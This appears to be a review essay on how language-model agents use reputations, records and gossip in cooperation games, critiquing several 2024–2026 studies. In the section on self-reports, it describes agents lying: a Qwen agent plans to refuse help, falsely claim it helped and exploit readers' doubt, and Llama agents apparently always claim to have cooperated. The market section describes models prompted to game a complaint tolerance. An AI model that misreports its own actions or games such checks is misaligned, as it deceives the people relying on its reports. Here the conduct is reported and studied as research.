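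Mediators and contracts did better because they leave agents less to guess about each other. An agent that can see its partner's record still has to predict how future partners will interpret its own. A *mediator* is a program with a published plan that chooses actions for any agent that delegates to it. It might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. A *contract* attaches payments to actions once everyone has signed it. If each cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma receives 2 points from its partner, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

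According to the lay summary of *CoopEval*, cooperation reached near-perfect levels in simulations where models could adapt to maximise success. The result holds for fixed partners, mediators and contracts. For example, when Tewolde and colleagues let better-earning models gradually replace the others, the score with fixed partners rose from 0.587 to 0.992. But they could not run the simulation for reputation, so nobody knows whether such selection would help in that case.

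The experiment also lacks a condition in which agents change partners every round without seeing any history. The rise from 0.072 to 0.321 therefore combines the effect of the record with the effect of playing many rounds. Theory predicts almost no cooperation among strangers without records, but language models may not behave that way. The comparison between two kinds of record avoids this problem because only the information differs.

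### Longer and deeper histories

Adding the histories of partners' partners lowered the score in all four games. Nearly two thirds of the total drop came from the trust game, and the difference in the traveller's dilemma could easily be due to chance. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information does more harm than good, but the results of their further tests in the prisoner's dilemma are less clear.

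| Rounds visible | Chance of another round | Partners' histories | Plus their partners' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Results were better with the deeper record in two of the five settings. Each setting was repeated only three times, so the safest conclusion is that the deeper record didn't help.

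That is still surprising, since agents need this information to excuse a justified refusal. One likely reason is how the information was presented. With three rounds visible, a simple record for two players lists six past games. The deeper version lists fourteen, nested inside one another, and some appear more than once. To find out whether its partner had a good reason to defect, an agent has to trace a branch through several anonymous players. A line such as "refused agent 6, who had just defected against a cooperator" would give it the same fact directly. Tewolde and colleagues say their wording may be at fault and also cite Milinski and colleagues' finding that people favour simpler rules.

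Longer histories did not help either. Two visible rounds gave the best score for both kinds of record, though four did slightly better than three. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how longer recall erodes cooperation. But when Tewolde and colleagues tested fixed partners, the number of visible rounds made little difference, so the length of the text alone can't explain the result.

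They also found it counterintuitive that agents did better when another round was less likely, since a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The scoring could produce this result by itself. The program always ran fifteen rounds and weighted each by the chance of reaching it, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing is 70%, but only about 13% when it is 90%. If cooperation falls over time, identical behavior will score higher at 70%. Round-by-round cooperation rates would settle whether this explains the result. The reported scores don't, because they decline steadily as the chance of continuing rises with the simple record but not with the deeper one.

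### Why a good record earned so little

Agents responded to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system should achieve.

This comparison is flawed because everyone plays in every round, so only first-round partners lack a history. By the time an agent meets a recent cooperator, it has experienced other agents' defections and may have a poor record of its own. If it expects the partner to punish it for that record, defecting is sensible. The result therefore doesn't show that cooperating made an agent less trusted. Testing that would require introducing new agents partway through a game.

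Agents may also use records to exploit each other. In a single prisoner's dilemma, learning that a partner is likely to cooperate only makes defection more profitable, because defecting will probably earn 3 points instead of the 1 it earns against another defector. A record gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate only if the agent also considers how its choice will look to its next partner. Models that use records only to predict their partners' behavior will avoid defectors and take advantage of cooperators.

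Tewolde and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of partner make free-riding easier to get away with. The rules don't directly support this, since a defection stays visible to new partners for three rounds, but the agents may still have believed it. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the written reasoning in the reputation games. Reciprocity never appeared as a reason in those games, although it occasionally did with fixed partners. GPT-5.2 classified the written reasoning, and the reasons the models wrote may not be the ones that determined their choices.

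Their other suggestion, that a few uncooperative agents can disrupt cooperation across the whole group, fits the rules better. A persistent defector affects only its own games when partners are fixed, but when partners change, every agent eventually meets it. Any agent that refuses to cooperate with it then has a defection on its own record for the next three rounds. In the public goods game, an agent can't punish a defector without also withholding its contribution from a third player that did not defect.

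Retaliation of this kind can spread quickly because agents punish justified defections like any others. If agents defect against 90% of partners that defected in the previous round and 10% of those that cooperated, then starting from full cooperation, the defection rate reaches 10% in the second round, 18% in the third and more than 40% by the ninth. It eventually settles at 50%.

The record also did not reliably protect agents that cooperated at the start. In the first round of the public goods game, models other than Gemini chose to free-ride 50% to 100% of the time. With simple records, the two Gemini versions then earned about 1.01 points a round, barely more than if nobody had ever contributed, while Qwen earned 1.22.

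Tewolde and colleagues contrast the weak results for reputation with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, where they say people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But the people in that experiment were passing on kindness they had received, not responding to a stranger's record, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether language models are worse than people at using reputations.

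### Models do respond to reputation

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) isolated the response to a record by removing the other player. They gave each model a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and described an opponent by its recent moves and a score from −5 to 5, calculated as cooperative moves minus defections. Four cooperative moves and one defection, for example, gave a score of 3. In half of the 1,000 test trials, the model also read that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

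The *reputation gradient* is the rate of cooperation with opponents who score 3 to 5 minus the rate with opponents who score −5 to −3. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B |
| Reputation gradient | 0.532 | 0.372 |
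| Extra cooperation when the choice is public | 0.116 | 0.039 |

Both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models cooperated much more with opponents that had good records, and the effect was larger for the reasoning models. One group had three models and the other had two, so this difference may come from particular models rather than from reasoning.

Self-interest explains little of this behaviour. Defecting yields a higher payoff in a single anonymous round, whatever the opponent's score. If the choice is public, cooperating with *anyone* raises the model's own score by 1, so a model acting only to improve its reputation would have no reason to favour opponents with good scores. The models seem to follow a rule like "be nice to those who are nice", which they may have learned from human text. When choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with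 a perfect score than against those just below it, which may be a small sign of exploitation.

The models responded much more strongly to the opponent's record than to the prospect of others seeing their own. Agents in *CoopEval* likewise punished defectors but did not keep their own records free of defections.

The gradient also can't show whether reputation information raises cooperation overall. If most records are bad, a model that reads them carefully will cooperate less than one that sees none. Jung and colleagues included trials without a record, in which reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and instruction-tuned models 20%, but the trial set contained only ten of these, too few for a useful baseline.

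*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) used larger models and longer games. Each model played 20 rounds against one scripted partner. Before the game, it was told that a questionnaire had classified the partner as cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. This gave the model a label instead of a record of past actions, but it then saw the partner's moves during the game. The partner followed either a generous script, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. After each round, the model also saw a picture of the partner's face, with an expression that suggested cooperative intentions, competitive intentions or neither.

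The first study had 702 games for each of three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). The second had 180 for each of three newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2).

| What varied | Cooperation by the newer models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's strategy | 91.2% if generous, 17.7% if extortionate | 0.844 |
| Partner's reputation | 61.9% if positive, 41.5% if negative | 0.252 |
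| Partner's facial expression | no significant overall difference | 0.003 |

The effect size is partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. The label's effect of 20 percentage points is substantial, especially since the models could watch the partner's actions for 20 rounds, but those actions made more than three times as much difference.

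Among the older models, the effect size for reputation was 0.142 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.166 for Claude 3.5 and 0.660 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.016 in the earlier human experiment that de Melo and colleagues used for comparison. Runs of the same model vary less than people do, and lower unexplained variation makes the effect size larger even if the difference in cooperation is the same, so models don't necessarily respond to reputation ten or forty times as strongly as people do. The average cooperation rates from the first study also call for caution, because they include the human data and because the paper gives the same figure, 33.4%, for partners with a bad reputation and for extortionate ones, which is probably a mistake.

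Some of the older models' sensitivity to reputation was also misplaced. De Melo and colleagues had these models play a *harmony game*, in which cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, and the models cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o once justified defecting by citing its partner's competitive reputation, which should have been irrelevant. The newer models always cooperated in this game, so reputation didn't affect their choices where it shouldn't have.

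The models were told how long the game would last, and the newer ones differed in how they played the last round. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, as theory predicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a positive reputation, even though neither player could benefit from trust after that round.

### Where the disagreement comes from

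In all three studies, models respond to information about others. The studies differ in where that information comes from and whether the models' responses can change it.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Jung and colleagues | de Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | other agents, new each round | a described stranger | one scripted partner |
| Reputation | results of past games | score and recent moves | label from a questionnaire |
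| Who determines it | the agents | the researchers | the researchers |
| What it affects | average payoffs of the group | cooperation with good and bad partners | cooperation by one model |

Differences between the games probably explain most of the disagreement. If researchers keep the number of partners with good records steady, a model that rewards good records will cooperate often. If the agents' own actions create the records, each defection leads to others and good partners become scarce. The same tendency to reward good records can therefore produce a large reputation gradient in one study and little cooperation in the other.

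The form of the record may also matter. A single score or one-word label is much easier to use than a list of games in which the researchers replaced the action names with codes. No study has given agents the same information in both forms, so the effect of form remains a guess. A score would also remove the context that justifies a refusal.

The choice of model explains less of the difference between *CoopEval* and the study by de Melo and colleagues, since both included GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and both models responded to reputation in the latter. But models can differ a great deal when agents adapt to one another over time. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a donor game over several generations. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.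 As Tewolde and colleagues point out, each model played only against itself, and donors saw only what happened in the last round of the recipient's history and of the chain of partners before it. The results illustrate how small differences in generosity can accumulate, but they don't show how these models would fare in a mixed society or how today's models compare.

The instruction to maximise points can't by itself explain why agents scored lower with changing partners. It might make agents ignore everything except the current payoff, but Tewolde and colleagues gave it in every condition, and agents with fixed partners still reached 0.587.

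How agents interpret the instruction may matter more. Jung and colleagues also told models to maximise their total score over 30 rounds against scripted opponents. Qwen3-8B often worked out the best move for a single round and defected, without considering how the opponent would respond later. When the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate opponents grew from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

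Jung and colleagues didn't try the reminder in their reputation trials, which had only one round. Adding it to the changing-partner games in *CoopEval* would show whether agents cooperate more when they consider what their next partner will see. Replacing some of the agents with scripted cooperators would show how much of the problem comes from a shortage of cooperative partners.

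## Reputations that agents write, share and act on themselves

In *CoopEval*, the program compiled the records, so every reader got accurate facts. In other studies, the agents create the reputations themselves. After an encounter, an agent writes down what it thinks of its partner, tells others, and in some designs decides whether to deal with that partner again. This produces an evaluative reputation, which can be wrong and may not reach every agent.

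Reputations that agents write and share themselves can raise cooperation through *deterrence*, when an agent behaves better because others will judge it. They can also work through *partner choice*, when agents use these judgements to find better partners, or through *exclusion*, when so many agents refuse to interact with a defector that it has nobody left to exploit. Partner choice and exclusion may change only whom a defector meets, not how it behaves.

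### One defector's path through RepuNet

The most elaborate of these systems is RepuNet, which Ren and colleagues presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Its twenty agents all run on GPT-4o mini and start without ties to one another. A tie is one-way and means that one agent is willing to deal with another again. The researchers described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. Each step is a separate prompt to the model.

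Liam is one of the self-interested characters, and Akiko and Mateo are altruistic. In this invented example, Liam meets Akiko in a prisoner's dilemma.

1. Liam defects and Akiko cooperates, so he gets 5 points and she gets none.
2. Akiko writes a verdict on Liam's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence, perhaps "takes advantage of people who trust him". She also divides a weight of 1 among five levels, from very bad to very good. If the levels count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, then weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0 give Liam a score of −0.65.
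3. Liam updates his *self-reputation*, his idea of how others see him. He bases it on his character description, his memory of the encounter and his previous self-reputation.
4. Akiko decides whether she wants to deal with Liam again, and declines. Liam makes the same decision about her and, having just earned 5 points, may well say yes.
5. Akiko decides to gossip and picks Mateo to listen. Mateo summarises what she said and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account Akiko's reputation and how much earlier gossip he found unbelievable. He then revises his own verdict on Liam. If he has a tie to Liam, he can cut it.

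Liam never reads Akiko's verdict on him, which is stored only in her database and, through gossip, in Mateo's. The prospect of being judged can deter Liam only if he imagines the judgement when he updates his self-reputation or notices that others avoid him.

In this design, gossip can lead an agent to cut a tie but not to form one with an agent it has never met. If Liam reforms, good reports may improve Mateo's opinion of him, but he needs a new encounter to win back a tie. He may get one because the system still pairs some agents at random.

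### What happened when the researchers removed parts

Ren and colleagues ran RepuNet five times in each of three scenarios. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In another, residents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to use less electricity, and could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation. The third was an investment game in which one agent, the trustee, proposed how to divide the proceeds. If the investor accepted, the simulation doubled the investment, and the trustee then kept or broke the agreement.

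The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds. In the investment game, it reflects how often investments succeeded.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The gain from the full system is far larger than the variation between runs, and it appears with more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

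The investment game comes closest to a test of kept promises, because the trustee declares in its proposal what it will do. The investor's written assessment can record whether the trustee kept to the agreement. But it also covers competence and general helpfulness, so information about kept promises may not fully explain the rise from 17% to 98%.

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. Gossip might contribute more in a larger society, because twenty agents who meet repeatedly can learn most of what they need first-hand. Removing reputations lowered cooperation much more. Ren and colleagues write that it then fell below 20%, but in their results it was between 26% and 46%, and it fell below 20% only in the runs with neither gossip nor reputations.

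Gossip without stored verdicts may have been better than having neither, especially in the prisoner's dilemma. But the margins of error were 21 points there and 34 in the investment game, so cooperation may have collapsed in some runs and been high in others.

No version of the experiment removed partner choice alone. Agents without RepuNet could still form ties, but they had no reputations to base them on. In the electricity scenario, they connected with almost anyone. With RepuNet, agents with high reputations formed dense clusters and left those with low reputations at the edge of the network. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with snapshots from one run per scenario. They also report that agents who cooperated more had better reputations, which is unsurprising because agents write the reputations after seeing who cooperated.

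### Is the gossip really biased towards praise?

Ren and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, prefer to share positive gossip. In the electricity scenario, a sentiment classifier for tweets rated about 90% of the gossip as positive, and the most discussed agents had higher reputations.

But by the end of that scenario, 85% of agents had joined the programme, so most had given others something to praise. If agents were equally likely to gossip about each joiner and each refuser, and praised the joiners and criticised the refusers, about 85% of the gossip would be positive even without a preference for praise. To show a preference, Ren and colleagues would have to compare how often agents gossip after good and bad encounters.

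The prompt may also have encouraged kindness, since it described gossip as something potentially "constructive" to share with a friend. A sentiment classifier measures tone, so it could rate a polite warning as neutral even if the warning leads the listener to cut a tie.

### Public gossip without a choice of partner

RepuNet depends partly on altruistic agents that want to cooperate and only need protection. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes every agent self-interested and removes the choice of partner in its system, ALIGN.

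Their main test was a donor game with nine agents. The donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. The program pairs agents at random, and each pair meets only once across the 36 encounters, so nobody can return a favour or take revenge. Each agent acts as donor four times.

After each encounter, the recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a public message about the donor. The program adds the message to a log, which it includes in every later prompt along with the agent's private memories. Before choosing, donors read that the recipient will publish a message about them that future partners will see. In the runs without gossip, they read that nobody else will learn what they did. The runs with and without gossip therefore differ both in what agents know about others and in what they expect others to learn about them.

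The table shows how often donors gave. In the endless game, agents believed that play would continue indefinitely, although it stopped after 36 encounters.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
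| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in the endless game. The gain was similar for chat models (from an average of 11% to 87%) and reasoning models (from 0% to 85%).

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. When agents knew when the game would end, the results supported this for only two of the four chat models. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers a better comparison because Zhu and colleagues ran it both with and without thinking, and in this game the two versions behaved almost identically. They differed more in a prisoner's dilemma with five agents, where gossip raised cooperation from 0% to 100% with thinking and to 68% without.

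Most models stopped giving altogether if they knew which round would be the last, unlike the students in Duffy and Feltovich's laboratory. But the main prompts gave the models a hint for finding an equilibrium, which in games with a known end was to reason backward from the last round. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hint from the endless games, average cooperation in the donor game barely changed, but Kimi-K2's fell from 73% to 46% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 94% to 58%, while Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%.

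The best evidence for deterrence comes from varying the *discount factor* in the prompt, which is the value today of a point earned in the next round. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, cooperation can be worthwhile only if this factor is at least 0.2, the ratio of cost to benefit, as in Sigmund's model.

| Discount factor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 80% | 100% |
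| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini had access to the same public log at every discount factor, but gave only when a good reputation was worth more than what they gave up. GPT-4o Mini gave regardless, so avoiding a bad reputation can't be its main reason for giving. This affects how to interpret RepuNet, whose main results also come from GPT-4o Mini.

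These agents cooperated much more often than the ones in *CoopEval*, which cooperated 41% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Their incentives to cooperate were stronger, with a discount factor of 0.99 against a threshold of 0.2, compared with 0.8 against 0.5 in *CoopEval*. Each society also consisted of copies of one model, so there were no habitual defectors from another model to set off a chain of refusals. The agents also read judgements in plain words instead of lists of coded actions.

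Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the words in messages by letting recipients send only a 1 or a 0. Without an explanation of what these meant, average cooperation across the eight models was 43%. It rose to 77% when all agents knew that 1 meant approval, compared with 86% for full messages. For o4-mini, the explanation alone raised cooperation from 20% to 99%. Most of the benefit of language therefore seems to come from agents knowing how others will read a signal. The remaining gap between 77% and 86% comes from four models, whose results varied a lot between runs.

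Some agents did not account for how the log might affect the way others treated them later. A Gemini agent refused to give on the grounds that there was "no mechanism for future retaliation or reward", even though its prompt included a warning that the recipient would publish a message.

### Who writes the review, and is it true?

Under Zhu and colleagues' rules, only the recipient publicly reviews each interaction. If a donor refuses to help a known defector, the defector writes the review and has no obvious reason to add that it deserved the refusal. Standing, the rule that excuses justified refusals, thus depends on readers checking earlier reviews of the defector.

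Zhu and colleagues tested how societies of agents respond to a member that always defects. The other agents gave to it less often as encounters with it accumulated. But the defector also stayed silent, so donors who refused it got no bad reviews from it. The test would have been harder if the defector had complained about every refusal.

Recipients also have little reason to be truthful. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues derive, honest gossip is a best reply only because the message a recipient sends doesn't affect that recipient's payoff, so lying would be an equally good reply.

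Models mostly praised donors who gave. When donors refused, reasoning models usually criticised them, while chat models were more often neutral. The models were gentler in the prisoner's dilemma, where only about 40% of messages about a defection had a negative tone. A neutral message can still report the defection accurately, so these figures don't measure truthfulness.

Some messages were plainly false. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to give, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had given. Neither message would obviously benefit its writer, and confusion is at least as likely an explanation as lying.

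Agents had a clearer motive to deceive when Zhu and colleagues let donors publish reports on their own actions alongside the recipient's message.

| Model | Cooperation, recipient's message only | Cooperation, with self-reports | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no thinking | 94% | 73% | 88% |
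| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that gossip still works for most models. But cooperation collapsed for three of the eight, although recipients could still publish everything they had published before. The Llama agents cooperated in 15% of rounds and reported honestly in 15%, as they would if they always claimed to have cooperated.

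The extra channel seems to have given these models an alternative to earning a good reputation. One Qwen agent reasoned that it could refuse to give, claim that it had given, and rely on later readers being unsure whom to believe. This tactic involves a false report about the past rather than a broken declaration about the future, but agents might also use it against a word-deed record if they were allowed to dispute its entries.

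### Five players who remember past games

Agents in a third experiment do choose their partners, but the game requires some of them to deceive. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of *The Resistance: Avalon* in a row.

At the start of each game, the program secretly makes three players good and two evil. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, and the players discuss it and vote. Evil players on the team can secretly sabotage the mission. The good players win if three of the five missions succeed, unless the evil players then identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

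After each game, the program reveals all roles, and every agent writes a short assessment of itself and of each other player. These notes go into the prompts for later games. The agents used them, citing past behaviour 105 times over the 50 games.

Agents' reputations varied with the roles they had played. Other agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. For Alice, the counts were 28 and 1. The agents writing the reputations already knew the roles, so this is weaker evidence of insight than it seems. An agent that has just learned that Bob was evil may call a cautious remark "subtle" when it would otherwise have called it "straightforward".

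Ellawela then counted how many positive words, such as "trustworthy", "reliable" and "solid", each player had received by game 20. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the most (Alice and Diana) took part in 150 approved missions between them, 46% more than the 103 for the two with the fewest (Bob and Eve). The difference was 38% when cases in which leaders chose themselves were excluded.

A good reputation from earlier games can't show whether a player is evil in the current one, because the program assigns roles afresh, but it might show how the player tends to play. Eve once preferred a pair for the first mission because it "historically plays a bit more conservatively". A leader can reasonably choose such players without trusting that both are good, because a cautious evil player might let the first mission succeed.

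Past skill is another possible explanation, though Ellawela didn't compare inclusion with how often players had won or how well they had played. The positive words mostly describe how dependable a player seemed, so the reputation is closer to trust than to skill. It is less certain that this reputation caused the extra invitations. Players who happen to be good more often will collect more praise, and players on successful missions may be praised because leaders included them. Bob already favoured Alice and Diana in game 3, long before the count at game 20. With five copies of one model and a single series of games, leaders may have kept choosing players they first favoured by chance.

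Ellawela could settle much of this by comparing players who had the same role in the same seat, or by swapping the names in the agents' notes halfway through. If invitations then changed to match the swapped notes, reputation would be the cause.

Some agents noticed the risk of relying on past reputations. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil.

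The findings on deception concern trust within a single game. Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed so that others would trust them later, much like the patient opportunist in Sobel's theory. They did so in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, compared with 27 of 76 when it had a low one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01, but it assumes the games were independent, which they weren't entirely because agents carried memories from one game to the next. Still, more reasoning may help agents both earn trust and exploit it.

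The study also compares games with and without memory, for groups of five to ten players. Evil won 48 of 60 games without memory and 40 of 60 with it. Memory may therefore have helped the good players, but the p-value is about 0.15. The players' notes also contained advice to themselves as well as opinions about others, so good players might have won more often because they had learned to play better.

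### Does exclusion raise cooperation or hide defectors?

None of these experiments separates deterrence, partner choice and exclusion completely, but some comparisons come closer than others.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| RepuNet on or off | verdicts, self-reputation, gossip and the basis for ties | all three together |
| Public gossip on or off | the log and the donor's expectation of a review | deterrence and refusal to help |
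| Public gossip with different discount factors | the value of a future reputation | mainly deterrence |
| Public gossip with a permanent defector | how often others have met it | refusal to help, since nothing deters it |
| *Avalon* with or without memory | notes on others and on oneself | partner choice or better play |

Excluding defectors can raise the measured cooperation rate without making any agent more cooperative. Suppose ten agents always cooperate, ten always defect, and all play equally often. The cooperation rate is 50%. If the cooperators then refuse to play with the defectors, and the defectors stop playing, the rate rises to 100%. If the defectors instead keep playing each other and the researchers count those games, the rate stays at 50%.

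Exclusion can also produce a real gain by protecting agents that would otherwise stop cooperating. This probably happened in RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma. Without the reputation system, only 9% of choices were cooperative. If all agents played equally often, the ten altruistic agents cooperated at most 18% of the time, so even they had largely stopped. With the system, the rate was 93%, so many altruists must have cooperated again. On the same assumption, the self-interested agents defected in at most 14% of their choices. Either they changed their behaviour too, or they played less often than the others.

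The electricity scenario is more informative because joining the programme doesn't require a partner, so even an agent with no ties has to decide. If the 85% rate covers all twenty agents, on average seventeen joined, including at least seven of the ten whom the researchers had described as reluctant to make sacrifices. Exclusion can't have produced that result by removing refusers from the count.

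The refusers may have had reasons other than fear for their reputations. They had talked to agents that favoured the programme, and after each conversation the model had to assess how trustworthy and helpful they were. Repeated questions like these may push a model towards the answer that sounds virtuous, whether or not anyone else sees it. Ren and colleagues could test this by having agents write verdicts as before, but hiding the verdicts from every later prompt and pairing the agents at random.

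## Records that are wrong, disputed or manipulated

In the experiments on kept and broken declarations, including those by Duffy and Feltovich, Bhandary and colleagues, and Payne, the researchers or their software kept the log, and no participant could forge or dispute an entry. Even an accurate log could mislead, as when Payne's accident rule made honest players look like liars. Outside a simulation, someone has to observe the action, compare it with the declaration and report the result, and can make a mistake or lie.

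### Honest agents with bad records

If each entry is wrong with probability 10%, an agent that always keeps its word has a clean five-turn record with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A neighbour that trusts only clean records will reject this agent 41% of the time. If one bad entry counts forever, the chance that two honest neighbours both still have clean records after ten turns is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

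Errors do more damage when agents retaliate, because a false entry can provoke a real attack. Suppose two agents promise peace every turn, and each attacks if the log shows that the other broke its promise on the previous turn. One false entry can then set off a chain of retaliation, as a defection can among *CoopEval*'s changing partners. If 10% of entries are wrong, the share of peaceful moves likewise drifts down to 50%.

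If each agent forgives a third of the broken promises it sees, the share of peaceful moves settles at 86% instead. But the agents also forgive real attacks. Against a neighbour that always attacks, an agent using the strict rule stays peaceful only on the 10% of turns when the log is wrong, while a forgiving agent stays peaceful on 40% of turns.

Forgiveness has a similar drawback when agents read several entries at once. The table shows how often three kinds of agent pass a check of their last five entries if each entry has a 10% chance of being wrong.

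| Actual behaviour | No broken entries allowed | One allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its word | 59% | 92% |
| Breaks its word 40% of the time, at random | 7% | 30% |
| Breaks its word exactly once every five turns | 7% | 69% |

Allowing one broken entry protects most honest agents, but it gives a bigger advantage to an agent that lies sparingly, which can save its one lie for the turn when a backstab gains the most.

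Letting agents dispute entries would correct some errors, but liars have just as much reason to dispute accurate ones. When Zhu and colleagues let donors publish their own accounts of their actions, cooperation collapsed for three of eight models. Disputes are useful only if they require evidence that a liar can't produce. In Payne's game, for example, the program could identify accidental escalations and could have marked them in the log.

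### How much forgiveness a market can afford

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies forgiveness in a simulated market where language models write product listings and compete for sales. The platform is meant to punish merchants for invented claims but can't check which claims are true. It receives only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

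Their rule lowers a merchant's reputation only for complaints above a tolerance τ, set slightly higher than the rate that honest merchants attract:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice a false claim. In the experiments, λ is 3.6, so a merchant with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as one with a reputation of 0.

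Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the tolerance, and 91% to 96% under four other penalty rules.

A liar can avoid a penalty by keeping its false claims just below the tolerance τ. In the standard setting, a liar that calculated perfectly could do harm of 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1, without penalty. When false complaints were four times as common, this rose to 0.125, because the tolerance has to grow with the error rate. The four language models tested were much worse at staying below τ. When the prompt told them to exploit the tolerance, 47% to 77% of the claims they added were false, and their reputations fell sharply. However, all four date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may calculate better.

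The penalty alone hardly changed the merchants' behaviour. They cut back on invented claims only when the program followed a drop in reputation with a note containing instructions to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect. As with the reminder that Jung and colleagues gave to Qwen3-8B, these agents had the relevant information but didn't use it until the prompt directed them to.

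A tolerance protects against accidental complaints but not organised ones. Rivals can file enough false complaints to push an honest merchant's total above τ, and the merchant then receives the same penalty as a liar. Yang and colleagues left colluding merchants for future work.

### Two observers and one refusal

Agents can also disagree about what an accurate entry means. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people as good or bad in 43,200 short scenes. In each scene, the person being judged helps or refuses to help someone the model already considers good or bad.

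All the models except Llama 2 7B generally rated helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. They differed on how to treat bad people, as do the four best-known rules. Two of these are image scoring, which is based only on the action, and standing, under which justified refusals don't count as bad.

| | Image scoring | Standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a bad person | good | good | bad | bad |
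| Refuses a bad person | bad | good | bad | good |

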